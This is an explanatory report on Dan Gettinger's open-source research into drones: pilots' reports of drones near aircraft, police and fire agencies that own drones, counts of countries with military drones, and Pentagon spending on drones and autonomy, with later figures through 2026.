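# Dan Gettinger on Military Drones and Autonomous Weapons

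## Who is Dan Gettinger, and what did he find about drones inside the United States?

Dan Gettinger researches crewed and uncrewed aircraft and defence policy. He is known mostly for compiling data from public records on which countries' armed forces have drones, how much the Pentagon asks Congress to spend on them, which American police and fire departments own them, and how many types carry a built-in warhead. In 2012, in his last year at Bard College in New York State, he and a fellow student, Arthur Holland Michel, founded the Center for the Study of the Drone. Much of his work came out under its name until 2020.

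In 2014, Gettinger and Holland Michel described how they founded the Center for the Study of the Drone in Bard College's *Military and Civilian Implications*. A seminar on Thucydides had interested Gettinger in how the choice of weapons shaped the strategies of the Greek city-states, and he wrote his final-year project on drones and modern warfare. Holland Michel, who was studying history and writing, suggested a centre. They recruited several faculty members and helped to design a course. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen were then at their height, the CIA would not acknowledge them, and the founders thought hardly anyone in the public debate knew what a drone was. They chose research and teaching over advocacy. The centre's stated purpose was to equip policymakers and the public for a "robust public debate" about civilian as well as military drones. Thomas Keenan, who directed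 Bard's Human Rights Project, was its academic coordinator.

Gettinger, Holland Michel and colleagues (2014), in *The Drone Primer*, covered drones in sixteen short chapters, on topics from the radio links that steer a Predator to the laws of war, privacy and drone art. They wanted to write an impartial introduction and said they had no political agenda. In the chapter on government agencies, they could not tell from the number of federal permits how many agencies had drones, a problem that would occupy Gettinger for years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, reported 545 active permits for government drones in December 2013. But an agency needed a separate permit for each model and each block of airspace, and the FBI alone had obtained at least eight since 2010.

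Gettinger was a fellow at the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2018–19, while he was studying the spread of military drones, the subject of his *Drone Databook* (2019). The Center stopped active work in the spring of 2020 and left its publications online. A later biography, on Abbey's page for his book *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, describes him as an independent consultant and an analyst at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies. By 2023 he was working at the Vertical Flight Society, a professional body for people who work on helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically.

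A few terms recur in Gettinger's work. A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard. He uses the word interchangeably with "unmanned aerial vehicle" when writing about aircraft, but as a student he argued that an uncrewed submarine was a drone too. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a function, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing it at that moment. Gettinger and colleagues saw automation and autonomy as a gradient with no clear dividing line, and placed a drone that flies between pre-set GPS points near the simple end. A one-way attack drone is an expendable aircraft with a built-in warhead that detonates when it hits its target. It is also a loitering munition if it can circle over an area until an operator or its own sensors find something to hit. Open-source research relies only on public material, such as official records, budget books, satellite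 images, press reports and social media.

### Pilots' reports of drones near aircraft

By 2015 small camera drones had become a consumer product. The FAA thought Americans might buy a million of them over the holiday season, and pilots' reports of drones rose from 10 incidents in May 2014 to 100 in May 2015. In *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters*, Gettinger and Holland Michel (2015) tried to establish how dangerous these incidents were.

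Gettinger and Holland Michel worked from short narratives by pilots and air traffic controllers, most from the FAA and some from the Department of the Interior. The FAA had released more than 1,000 reports in two batches, in November 2014 after newspapers asked for them and in August 2015 after an employee leaked several hundred to *The Washington Post*. Gettinger and Holland Michel went through each one. They removed duplicates and cases that posed no risk to aircraft, such as a drone near a stadium, and corrected mistakes, such as two swapped letters in an airport code that had moved an incident from Rhode Island to Bulgaria. Where they could, they filled gaps from a NASA database of confidential safety reports and from the press. An intelligence official at a federal agency also checked their list against non-public records to make sure they had missed nothing significant, which is help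 that open-source researchers seldom get. They ended with 921 incidents between December 2013 and September 2015.

They sorted these into two groups. An incident was a "close encounter" if any one of four things was true:

- the drone came within 500 feet of the aircraft;
- the pilot declared a near midair collision;
- the pilot took evasive action;
- the pilot's words implied danger, for example "almost hit" or "passed just above".

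Every other incident was a "sighting", meaning a drone flying above its legal ceiling of 400 feet, or near an airport or aircraft, with no clear potential for a collision. The 500-foot line comes from the FAA's definition of a near midair collision, which the agency wrote for two crewed aircraft. Gettinger and Holland Michel used it as a baseline but did not apply it mechanically. They reasoned that an incident with no recorded distance could still be serious, because drone operators may not have a pilot's training and drones carry no transponder to broadcast their position.

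By this rule, 327 incidents (35.5 percent) were close encounters and 594 were sightings. Of the close encounters, 116 involved multi-engine jets, 90 of which were commercial. Another 125 involved single-engine propeller planes, and 38 involved helicopters. The drone was reportedly within 50 feet of the aircraft in 51 cases, and 28 pilots said they had manoeuvred to avoid it. Nine in ten incidents with a recorded altitude took place above 400 feet.

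Three months earlier, the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the American association of model-aircraft hobbyists, had reviewed 764 FAA reports from November 2014 to August 2015 and arrived at a figure one-tenth the size. According to AVweb's *Drone-Airplane Conflicts Are Rare*, the AMA accepted only 27 of them, 3.5 percent, as legitimate reports of close calls or near misses. 50SkyShades' *Drone Hobbyists Find Flaws in "Close Call" Reports to FAA* says that pilots described evasive action ten times. The AMA had a stake in the answer because it feared that the public was blaming hobbyists unfairly. It was also right to complain that the FAA had announced all the reports as "close calls", although they included military crashes and a UFO.

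The two studies drew largely on the same reports, so the gap comes from their tests. The AMA looked for pilots who themselves described a near miss, while Gettinger and Holland Michel looked first at distance. In one of their examples, the first officer of a Delta flight descending towards Los Angeles saw a square, bright red drone pass 150 feet to the right of the jet. They count any drone at that distance as a close encounter, whatever the pilot calls it, but the AMA's test also requires the pilot to describe a near miss. This accounts for most of the difference. Of the 327 close encounters, 241 had a stated distance under 500 feet, which is 26 percent of all 921 incidents. The other 86, or 9 percent of all incidents, qualified through a pilot's declaration, manoeuvre or choice of words.

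Both groups analysed the next batch of FAA reports, 582 records from August 2015 to January 2016, so their criteria can be compared almost directly. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *An Analysis of the FAA's March 2016 UAS Sightings* (2016) again described "very few near misses"; *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) gives the academy's count as 19, or 3.3 percent. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Analysis of New Drone Incident Reports* classed just over one third as close encounters. Each group's result was similar to its earlier one. A third group, the Unmanned Aircraft Safety Team, applied the FAA's 500-foot criterion to 3,417 reports and found that 16 percent met it.

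Both rules have a flaw. The AMA's depends on the pilot's choice of words. In June 2015, a pilot over Charlottesville, Virginia, reported a drone 25 feet away and no time to react, which is a near miss whether or not the report uses that phrase. The Center's rule puts that incident in the same class as one with a drone 450 feet away. For readers who want to know how often a collision was really close, the 51 incidents at 50 feet or less are probably more useful than the headline figure of 327.

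Even those 51 are estimates made by eye at speed, and neither study could check them. Wallace and colleagues quote an official acknowledgement that such reports are unreliable because nobody can verify that the object was a drone. In August 2021 news outlets reported that an airliner leaving Chicago had struck a drone; the FAA later said that it had probably hit a Mylar balloon. The highest incident in the 2015 data is a sighting over Georgia at 29,000 feet, much higher than a consumer quadcopter can fly, so the pilot saw either a much larger aircraft or something else. Other drones go unreported because small ones are very hard to spot from a cockpit.

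Sensors avoid part of this problem. Wallace and colleagues used a receiver on a hotel roof at Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport to pick up the radio links between drones and their controllers. From August 2018 to July 2021, it logged 459,549 flights by 28,995 drones. The researchers compared these tracks, in ten-second steps, with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and flagged every pair that came within 500 feet. They found 24 such pairs, of which eleven involved airliners, seven involved helicopters and six involved private or other general aviation aircraft. That is about one near collision for every 19,000 drone flights. Studies of pilot reports can't produce this rate because the reports leave out flights on which nothing happened.

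The risk was also concentrated. Three drones accounted for 13 of the 24 cases, and one of them, flying along a runway approach, came close to eight airliners in 84 minutes. Pilot reports in the FAA's database for Dallas, Fort Worth and the airport fell slightly, from 71 sightings in 2019 to 66 in 2020, while the near collisions found by the sensor study rose from one to 14. Some of that rise may come from a rule that required more aircraft to broadcast their position from January 2020, and eight of the 14 involved that single drone. Still, the comparison suggests that a trend in reports is not a reliable guide to a trend in danger. The sensor detected only drones made by DJI, the Chinese market leader, and one busy airport cannot represent the whole country.

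The FAA still publishes drone sightings, and they remain frequent. In *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, Magill (2026) reports 320 sightings near airports from January to March 2026 and 601 from April to June. The increase is mostly seasonal, since the second quarter of 2025 had 617. Magill opens by calling all of these "close encounters", which repeats the confusion of 2015, because the FAA's figure covers every reported sighting near an airport, no matter how far away the drone was. Sightings have not become much easier to verify. In late June 2026, a JetBlue pilot approaching New York reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

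### Police, fire and emergency agencies that own drones

Gettinger's other domestic project tracked which state and local public safety agencies own drones. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Public Safety Drones 2017* (2017) counted at least 347 such agencies in April 2017. *Public Safety Drones* (Gettinger, 2018) counted 910 in May 2018, and *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (Gettinger, 2020) counted 1,578 in March 2020.

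The database that the Center for the Study of the Drone (2017) released with the first edition shows how he identified the agencies. Each row names an agency and links to the evidence. For the sheriff of Adams County, Wisconsin, the evidence is an FAA registration, and for the police in Abilene, Texas, it is a story in the local newspaper. For Barnstable, Massachusetts, it is police documents from a public records request, and for Assumption Parish, Louisiana, it is a photograph on the sheriff's Facebook page. In 2018 Gettinger also used a list of flight permits that the news organisation MuckRock had obtained from the FAA under the Freedom of Information Act. He found 94 new agencies through the list and verified each with a second source. He also contacted 34 agencies directly for that edition, and the Center contacted about 40 for the next.

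A count made this way includes only drone programmes that someone has put on record, and it misses some of those at first. Part of the rise from 347 to 910 therefore comes from programmes that the first edition missed. According to the dates in the 2018 edition, at least 406 agencies had started drone programmes by the end of 2016, so the first edition had missed at least 59. Growth was still fast, with another 334 agencies starting programmes in 2017, an increase of 82 percent. Gettinger rightly called the 2018 figure an estimate and the 2020 one a "barometer".

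In 2020, law enforcement made up 1,103 of the 1,578 agencies with drones, or 70 percent, mostly municipal police (559) and county sheriffs and police (470). Fire and rescue services accounted for 326 and emergency management for 149. In the 2018 edition, Gettinger compared drone owners with the 338 public safety agencies that flew crewed aircraft and found that only 80 agencies had both. Drones had brought aerial surveillance to departments too small to run a helicopter. Cities whose police had drones employed an average of 272 law enforcement staff, compared with 2,409 in cities whose police flew crewed aircraft.

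Price explains much of that. The median agency spent $12,000 on equipment, among the 283 for which Gettinger had details in 2020. Donations paid for the drones in 118 cases and the ordinary budget in only 32, so many departments acquired them without going through the annual budget process. Most were off-the-shelf models, and 924 agencies had at least one made by DJI. DJI and the Open Society Foundations helped pay for the 2020 edition, but the Center said it kept sole control of the research.

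Gettinger counted the agencies that own drones, which is a poor guide to how much they use them. A sheriff with one unused quadcopter, an agency that bought a drone only for training and a department that flies every day each add one to the total. Gettinger recorded makes, numbers, costs and, for 120 agencies, how many officers had trained to fly, but not flights, their purposes or what happened to the video. The count also excludes federal agencies and departments that borrow a drone or hire an operator. The last omission is sizeable, since Customs and Border Protection flew its large drones 687 times in support of other agencies between 2010 and 2012, as Gettinger and colleagues had reported in 2014. One flight, for a sheriff in North Dakota who would not appear on a list of owners, led to the first reported arrest in the United States to follow from drone surveillance.

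The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Public Safety* promised a new edition every year, but the Center closed within months of the third. Its count of 1,578 dates from early 2020 and should not be read as describing the police fleet of 2026. Debate has since turned to the flights themselves. SecurityInfoWatch's *Police Drone Backlash Addressed in New Public Safety Report* gives an example of what police can disclose: at 11:23 p.m. on 8 May 2025, a drone helped patrol officers in Silver Spring locate a person with a gun. Not everyone thinks disclosure is enough. In March 2024, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union called for curbs on police drones over public gatherings.

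## How many countries have military drones, and how did he count them?

In *The Drone Databook*, Gettinger (2019) counted 95 countries whose armed forces had drones in service, up from about 60 in 2010. An update in March 2020, shortly before the Center closed, raised the figure to 102. The count excludes ground and sea vehicles, drones operated by civilian agencies, and most drones from before the 1980s.

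Before the Databook, the Center and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released the Drone Database in January 2017. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Weekly Roundup 1/30/17* (2017) reports that it covered over 150 drones from 48 countries. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* describes these as drones in production, so the database would leave out a country that only bought its drones abroad. The Databook aimed to include those countries as well.

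### From sources to table entries

Gettinger spent a year on open-source research for the Databook, and sometimes also consulted public databases of arms exports. He searched in many languages, and the Databook lists the local terms needed for these searches, such as "İHA" for Turkish drones and "BSP" for Polish ones. Regional experts helped with translations and with understanding how each country organises its forces.

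Gettinger profiled 101 countries, using up to six kinds of evidence for each: its drone inventory, including planned purchases; drone units and their training; bases; operations; aircraft under development; and exports. He used only the inventory to decide whether a country counted as having military drones, but the other evidence can change one's impression of its drone program. Axios' *The military drone bonanza* (2019) highlighted South Korea, which had about as many drones as expected for its size but planned to train thousands of soldiers to fly small ones.

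Gettinger sorted the aircraft by take-off weight, using classes from a NATO standard for training drone operators. Class I drones weigh under 150 kilograms and range from handheld aircraft to larger ones that take off from a rail. A typical model flies for one to three hours. He also put loitering munitions in this class. Class II drones weigh 150 to 600 kilograms and typically fly for ten hours. Class III drones weigh over 600 kilograms and can fly for a day or more with a payload of several hundred kilograms. Many Class III drones can carry weapons, but some only gather intelligence.

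Where sources were old, partial or contradictory, Gettinger says he took "a conservative approach" and added a note. In *Drone Databook Update*, for example, Gettinger (2020) listed one case in Botswana and one in Bahrain as possible acquisitions and kept them out of the inventory tables. Botswana had reportedly received three Israeli Orbiter 2 systems for its special forces, but the purchase had become part of a dispute over public money and he could not establish what happened to the aircraft. American instructors had helped train Bahraini air force personnel on the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, but he could not tell whether Bahrain had bought any.

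Australia's profile shows how Gettinger turned sources into table entries. In May 2018 the trade magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* reported that the Australian Army was rolling out the Black Hornet, a tiny reconnaissance helicopter. Gettinger's table lists the model, maker (FLIR Systems), country of origin (the United States), class (I), year (2017), quantity (161) and operator, with a footnote to the article. For the navy's four ScanEagles, he cited a Boeing press release. For the army's Shadow, a Class II drone, he relied on a website that tracks Australian military aircraft, and noted that about 15 of the original 18 remained. The quantity column counts the aircraft a country acquired, so losses appear only where Gettinger found a record of them.

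According to the rest of the profile, an army regiment and a navy squadron fly Australia's drones. Australian drones made 22 flights in the Solomon Islands in 2003, and the air force's leased Israeli Herons flew more than 27,100 hours in Afghanistan.

The Databook's rules put aircraft that a country has chosen but will not receive for several years in a separate list of acquisitions. The same table breaks this rule by including six Tritons with an entry date of 2023 and 12 to 16 Reapers with an entry date of 2022, all large Class III aircraft. They also appear in the acquisitions list. The lease on the Herons had ended in 2017, so by the profile's account Australia had no Class III drones in service in 2019, but adding up the table would give at least 18.

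### What the Databook found

The update corrected or extended the entries for nearly 50 countries, and all the main totals went up.

| | September 2019 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with drones in service | 95 | 102 |
| Countries with Class I drones | 85 | 90 |
| Countries with Class II drones | 44 | 45 |
| Countries with Class III drones | 31 | 35 |
| Drone types in service | 171 | 181 |
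| Military units that fly drones | 269 | 280 |
| Bases and test sites | 236 | 247 |

The number of countries with large (Class III) drones almost doubled, from 16 in 2009 to 31 in 2019, while the number with any military drone rose by an estimated 58 percent. Manufacturers in only seven countries produced the Class III drones then in service, compared with 33 countries for Class I. Most armed forces therefore relied on imports, and 63 of the 95 had bought all or most of their drones abroad. Seventy-nine countries other than China, Israel and the United States flew at least one model from one of those three.

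At least ten countries were believed to have carried out drone strikes, including the United States, Britain, Israel, Nigeria, Iraq and Azerbaijan. About 30 more had, or were trying to get, drones that could carry weapons.

Gettinger uses the units and bases as evidence that drones had become a regular part of armed forces. He found start dates for 173 units, 113 of which had formed in the previous ten years. Newer units may be overrepresented, since a squadron formed in 2018 leaves more traces online than one formed in 1988. The list of bases leans towards large aircraft because hand-launched drones need no runway.

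### What the headline numbers include

A country enters the count when it gets its first military drone, whatever the drone can do. A comparison of the two editions suggests that the seven countries added in March 2020 were the Bahamas, Cyprus, Ghana, Guyana, Libya, Morocco and Niger. The evidence for Ghana is a video of a military parade in which the army displayed a small Chinese aircraft called the Believer. For Libya, it is a report by United Nations experts that the internationally recognised government had received at least 12 Turkish Bayraktar TB2 armed drones and lost several to anti-aircraft fire. Each country raised the total by one. Gettinger seems to have counted the Bahamas because of a contract awarded in January 2020, although his table gives no year of introduction, and this is hard to reconcile with his caution over Bahrain.

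The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) offers a reason to count this broadly, arguing that a drone without weapons can still be deadly because it makes strikes by other weapons possible. That report, citing the Databook, puts only 12 of the 95 countries in the armed group. A separate table in the update lists ten countries that operated armed drones, not counting loitering munitions, and another 18 whose drones could carry weapons but apparently did not. So "102 countries have military drones" is a fair summary of Gettinger's finding, but it does not mean that 102 countries can carry out a drone strike.

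Gettinger's estimate of the total number of drones is much less reliable than his count of countries. He confirmed 21,000 drones in service and thought the real figure was probably above 30,000. He had quantities for only about two-thirds of the systems in the inventories, and none for China or Iran, which both have many drones. If the missing third resembled the rest, the total would be about 31,500, but China's drones alone could make that far too low. The interviewer in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Five Good Questions*, published in 2020, spoke of "up to 30,000" drones, which turns Gettinger's probable minimum into a maximum.

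A world total doesn't show what kinds of drones countries have, because it counts a small quadcopter the same as a Reaper. The Databook gives numbers for roughly 530 drones in Australian service, and 511 of them were either DJI Phantoms, a consumer quadcopter, or Black Hornets.

### Why other counts differ

The Databook lists more than a dozen earlier studies and warns that their totals may not match its own or each other's. The total hardest to reconcile with Gettinger's comes from the US Government Accountability Office. Its report *Nonproliferation* (2012) found that the number of countries that had acquired a drone system rose from about 40 in 2005 to more than 75. Gettinger counts about 60 countries for 2010.

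Both figures could be right. The GAO counted any country that had ever acquired a complete drone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, while Gettinger counted only those whose armed forces had one in service. The GAO could therefore have counted countries that Gettinger left out, such as those that had retired their drones or whose border police owned them. Gettinger may also have missed some early programmes, since he was looking back almost a decade. If so, the rise of 58 percent is too high. Starting from the GAO's 75, the growth to 95 would be about 27 percent at most, though that mixes two definitions.

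CNAS (2015) reported over 90 users four years before the Databook reported 95, but the CNAS figure includes non-state armed groups. These numbers can't be combined to show a trend.

### Why drones spread

In the 2020 interview with Inside Unmanned Systems, Gettinger gave several reasons for the spread of military drones. The technology had become easier to obtain, and some armed forces were adapting consumer drones. The United States had supplied drones to many of its partners. Israel had been the main exporter ten years earlier, but China was now selling them too, and Turkey and Russia wanted to. In *Number of Countries with Military Drone Programs Swells to 95* (2019), the Center for the Study of the Drone's press release for the Databook, he said that drones "are no longer the sole domain of technologically advanced militaries."

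His own data suggest that these causes explain the spread of different kinds of drones. Cheap technology explains the spread of small drones, which a country can make at home or buy in a shop. Only seven countries produce large drones, so their spread depended on who was willing to sell.

Turkey was Gettinger's main example of a new seller. In a late 2019 article on its drone industry, he wrote that ten years earlier it had relied on a few old American drones and some Israeli Herons. Its attempts to buy the Predator and the Reaper stalled amid opposition in Congress, and the Anka, a Turkish design, reportedly crashed within 15 minutes of takeoff on its first flight in 2010. By 2019 Turkey had about 94 TB2 drones, up from 38 at the end of 2017, and he thought about half were armed. Most of its drones could operate only about 100 miles from base, so it had built up a network of at least nine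 bases, many of them near the Syrian border or on the coast. It had used the drones against Kurdish fighters at home and in Syria and Iraq, and Turkey's Human Rights Association had documented strikes that it said killed civilians. Turkey had sold the TB2 to Qatar and Ukraine and was reportedly trying to sell it to Indonesia and Tunisia. Gettinger expected other countries to follow Turkey's example over the next decade.

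The course chapter *Uncrewed military systems* makes a similar argument about export controls in general. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal 1987 agreement among mostly Western states, the United States long sold its best drones only to close allies. China, which is not a member, sold drones to other countries, and Turkey built its own.

Gettinger was right about Turkish exports. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* (November 2026) counts 54 states that operate armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, the class of the Reaper and the TB2, up from 20 at the start of 2021. Of the 28 that joined in the past five years, 21 bought from Turkey. Tunisia and Indonesia both acquired the Anka, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). Gettinger's prediction that others would copy Turkey has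 been less accurate so far, at least for large armed drones, because most new operators have bought from Turkey instead.

The American role he described has shrunk, at least in Africa. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts 587 Chinese, 325 Israeli, 291 Turkish and 247 American drones in African countries. Only 29 of the American drones arrived after 2020.

### Counting drones in 2026

Nobody seems to have kept up the full count of countries with military drones. *Uncrewed military systems* says it is "almost impossible to keep track" using unclassified sources, notes that several tracking projects have stopped, and says only that it is fair to assume more than 100 countries have them. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a 2026 paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, gives 118 countries with armed drones. That is more than twice Drone Wars UK's figure, and the nearest citation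 is to a statistics website, so it is not a reliable update to the earlier count of 102. In any case, counting owners is of little use once more than half the world's countries have military drones.

An inventory is still useful for large aircraft, which cost millions, stay in service for years and show up on satellite images of runways. The Databook listed no active drones for Morocco in 2019, and Small Wars Journal now lists 279. The researcher still has to make judgements. Drone Wars UK includes Jordan, whose Chinese drones have reportedly left service, and Somalia, where the TB2s may belong to Turkish forces. The number of states in this group is growing more slowly, having gone from 43 at the end of 2023 to 54 now. Drone Wars UK suggests that the market may be nearly full, the main Turkish manufacturer may have reached its capacity, or buyers may be considering one-way attack drones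 instead.

Small drones are made and used in much larger numbers. According to Molloy, Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 they were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. A pilot steers these through video goggles, usually into a target. Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, the 21,000 drones that Gettinger confirmed worldwide would last them a little over three days.

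Such weapons are closer to ammunition than to aircraft, and a stock figure for them is out of date before it can be published. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. Monthly production and use are better measures, but they are harder to check from outside. Molloy's two figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile, because 200,000 a month is 2.4 million a year, little more than half of reported production. Some of the difference may be drones that were kept in stock or never reached the front, and some may be optimistic reporting, since the numbers come from officials and press reports and can't be checked against a count of parked aircraft.

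## How much did he find the Pentagon spending on drones and autonomy?

Gettinger counted $4.46 billion for drones in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2017, $6.97 billion for 2018 and $9.39 billion for 2019. These totals cover uncrewed aircraft, ground robots, boats and submarines, along with research on autonomy and weapons for shooting drones down. Congress could still change the requested amounts. An American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

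### How he made a total

The Pentagon did not publish a full total. Its annual summary of major weapons listed $2.6 billion for existing uncrewed aircraft in 2018, but that figure left out some spare parts and all the drones still in development. Many of the missing items were small. In *Drones in the Defense Budget*, Gettinger (2017) found that half of the drone items in the 2018 request were worth $10 million or less.

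Gettinger used the justification books that the armed services and defence agencies publish with each budget to explain where the money would go. He read the descriptions line by line and kept the items that seemed to be mostly or wholly about unmanned systems. He then added up the spending on purchases, research and development, and construction, such as hangars. His catalogue for 2013 to 2018 contains over 400 line items and projects.

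He left out classified programmes, which the public budget books do not describe, and the budgets for operations and personnel, which cover drone crews and upkeep. He also left out satellites and other supporting systems. Research spending was the hardest to count, because the services often pay for drone research out of general funds. In *Drone Spending in the Fiscal Year 2017 Defense Budget*, Gettinger (2016) gave the example of a $52.1 million Navy research package that covered uncrewed aircraft and autonomy, but also ship hydrodynamics and machinery. He could not tell how much of it was for drones, so he left it all out. He therefore thought the real totals were probably higher than his.

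In other ways his definition is broader than a reader might expect. The 2018 total includes $329 million for the Hellfire missiles that Predator and Reaper drones fire, and $110 million for drones the Air Force uses as practice targets. Counting missiles can distort trends in the total. Gettinger found that the 2017 request was $1.16 billion below the 2016 level, mainly because the big aircraft programmes were winding down. But the Air Force's Hellfire budget fell from nearly $700 million to $179 million in the same year, so almost half of the drop came from buying fewer missiles.

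### What the Pentagon asked for

In December 2013 the Pentagon published a 25-year plan for unmanned systems, in which it expected its spending on them to fall to $3.7 billion by 2018. The 2018 request was $3.3 billion higher. Gettinger attributes the difference to extra orders for armed drones, upgrades to older aircraft and large research budgets. The request included 11 Gray Eagles for the Army and 16 Reapers for the Air Force, mostly paid for from a war fund. As late as 2015, neither service had expected to buy any of these aircraft in 2018.

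Some of the $3.3 billion gap may exist because the Pentagon's forecast covered only buying and developing air, ground and sea systems. Removing counter-drone weapons, stand-alone autonomy research, construction and Hellfire missiles from Gettinger's total leaves about $5.7 billion. This is still $2 billion above the forecast, so he was right that the Pentagon had badly underestimated its own spending.

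The 2019 request was larger again. In *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request*, Gettinger (2018) counted $9.39 billion and 3,447 vehicles, up from 807 vehicles in the 2018 request. About 3,070 of the vehicles were small aircraft, including 1,084 "Soldier Borne Sensors", tiny drones for infantry squads that cost about $16,000 each. The vehicle count excludes 1,618 Switchblades, small loitering munitions that he listed separately.

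Small drones account for the increase in the number of drones but very little of the increase in spending. The budget for buying them was about $279 million. The Reaper accounted for about $1.4 billion, which included only 29 new aircraft. The largest increase was for the MQ-25 Stingray, a drone the Navy was developing to refuel fighters in the air, whose budget rose from $224 million to $756 million. Counter-drone spending doubled to $1.05 billion, including $190 million for a laser weapon on ships.

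Congress made fairly small changes to the overall drone budget in these years. For 2017, it approved $162 million more than the Pentagon had requested. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Defense Spending on Drones* lists only these three editions. Gettinger returned to the subject with a spending chart in the Databook and later tallied the $622 million requested for one-way attack drones in fiscal 2024.

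### Autonomy, teaming and swarms

Gettinger put research on autonomy in a category called "autonomy, teaming, swarms". Teaming means crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together, and a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. In the October 2017 report, spending in this category grew every year, from $211 million in 2013 to $322 million in 2015, $431 million in 2017 and $457 million in the 2018 request. Its share of all drone spending rose from just under 4 percent to 6.6 percent.

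That growth is probably somewhat overstated. Gettinger warns that research projects often move within the budget as they mature. He could not count a project that was inside a general research fund in 2013, but he could count the same project if it had its own budget line by 2018.

One project of the kind he meant is Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. The 2018 request included about $30 million for it. DARPA wanted software that would let one person, such as a fighter pilot, supervise a group of existing drones while the drones coordinated the details with one another. Gettinger wrote that one goal for 2017 was an algorithm that would reassign targets within the group after a drone was lost.

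Project Maven used commercial artificial intelligence to identify and track objects in drone video, so that human analysts had less footage to watch. Gettinger reports that the project's budget was to rise from $60 million in 2018 to about $109 million in 2019, and that the Pentagon called Maven a "pathfinder" for putting AI into other systems.

Ghost Fleet was larger than both. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office wanted to convert existing ships into crewless vessels that could work together on dangerous missions. The details were secret, but the 2018 request included just over $200 million for it. In the report on the 2019 request, Gettinger counted the project's $187 million under sea vehicles rather than autonomy, although autonomy was its purpose. Moving it would have raised the 2019 autonomy total by more than a fifth. He likewise discussed a $51.5 million Army project on self-driving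 truck convoys under ground vehicles.

The category therefore covers stand-alone research projects, and much of the Pentagon's work on autonomy appears elsewhere in his tables. It is also a poor measure of spending on weapons that choose their own targets, because it includes software for analysts and research into how people and machines can cooperate, as well as projects closer to combat.

### One request, counted twice

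Gettinger counted the 2018 request in October 2017 and again in April 2018, to compare it with 2019. The second count was about 8 percent higher, and most of the increase was in autonomy.

| Millions of dollars | 2018 request, counted in October 2017 | 2018 request, counted in April 2018 | 2019 request, counted in April 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4,888 | about 5,000 | 6,045 |
| Ground vehicles | 340 | 310 | 429 |
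| Sea vehicles | 883 | 788 | 982 |
| Counter-drone | 401 | 529 | 1,052 |
| Autonomy, teaming, swarms | 457 | 834 | 866 |
| Total | 6,975 | about 7,500 | 9,390 |

Gettinger says his editions differ because Congress changes amounts, and the Pentagon moves money between projects and sometimes amends a budget after submitting it. He also says that some projects appear in later budget books with money for earlier years, although the earlier books did not list them.

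Changes by Congress and transfers between projects determine how much money the Pentagon ends up with, so they should not affect the size of a request. Late listings clearly did matter, since Hoover, a project that used machine learning on vehicle sensors to reduce operators' workload, received money in 2018 but first appeared in the 2019 books. Maven's $60 million for 2018 is also missing from the tables in the October 2017 report.

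These two projects explain only part of the $377 million increase in autonomy. Gettinger does not give Hoover's budget for 2018. If it was as large as the $74.5 million requested for 2019, Hoover and Maven together would account for about $135 million. He may also have moved some projects into the autonomy category, since his figures for ground and sea vehicles fell by about $125 million between the two counts, but he does not mention doing so. Even if all $125 million went to autonomy, nearly a third of the increase would remain unexplained. Neither report lists the projects that make up the autonomy total, so a reader cannot trace the rest.

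The reported growth in autonomy spending depends on which edition the figures come from, so a fair quotation takes both years from the same edition and names it. Comparing the October 2017 report's $457 million for 2018 with the April 2018 report's $866 million for 2019 gives growth of 89 percent in one year. The April 2018 report alone gives 4 percent. Growth between 2017 and 2018 also differs, at 6 percent in the October 2017 report and 52 percent in the April 2018 report.

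The headline totals have the same problem. They more than double, from $4.46 billion for 2017 to $9.39 billion for 2019, which overstates the growth in drone spending. The first report did not cover projects run directly by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, such as Ghost Fleet, and Gettinger later raised his 2017 figure twice. By April 2018 it was roughly $6.7 billion, counting what Congress had approved. Measured from that figure, spending still grew fast, rising about 40 percent by 2019.

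### Drone spending in 2025 and 2026

Drone funding is still spread across many budget lines, but people can now use software to help find it. In *DOD drone spending surges across 214 budget lines*, Sherman (2025) used a budget analysis tool to find money for uncrewed aircraft and counter-drone systems in at least 214 lines of the 2025 and 2026 budgets. Two weeks later, in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, Sherman (2025) traced the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous and remotely operated systems in 2026. The full 2026 request has more than 2,049 purchase and research lines, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2026 Weapons*.

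The 348 lines came from a search of the justification documents for the words "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". This is much quicker than Gettinger's method, and others can repeat it exactly. But it also picks up programmes that mention autonomy only in passing, and misses any described in other words. Gettinger counts only items that are mostly or wholly about unmanned systems, which avoids the first problem but depends on his judgement.

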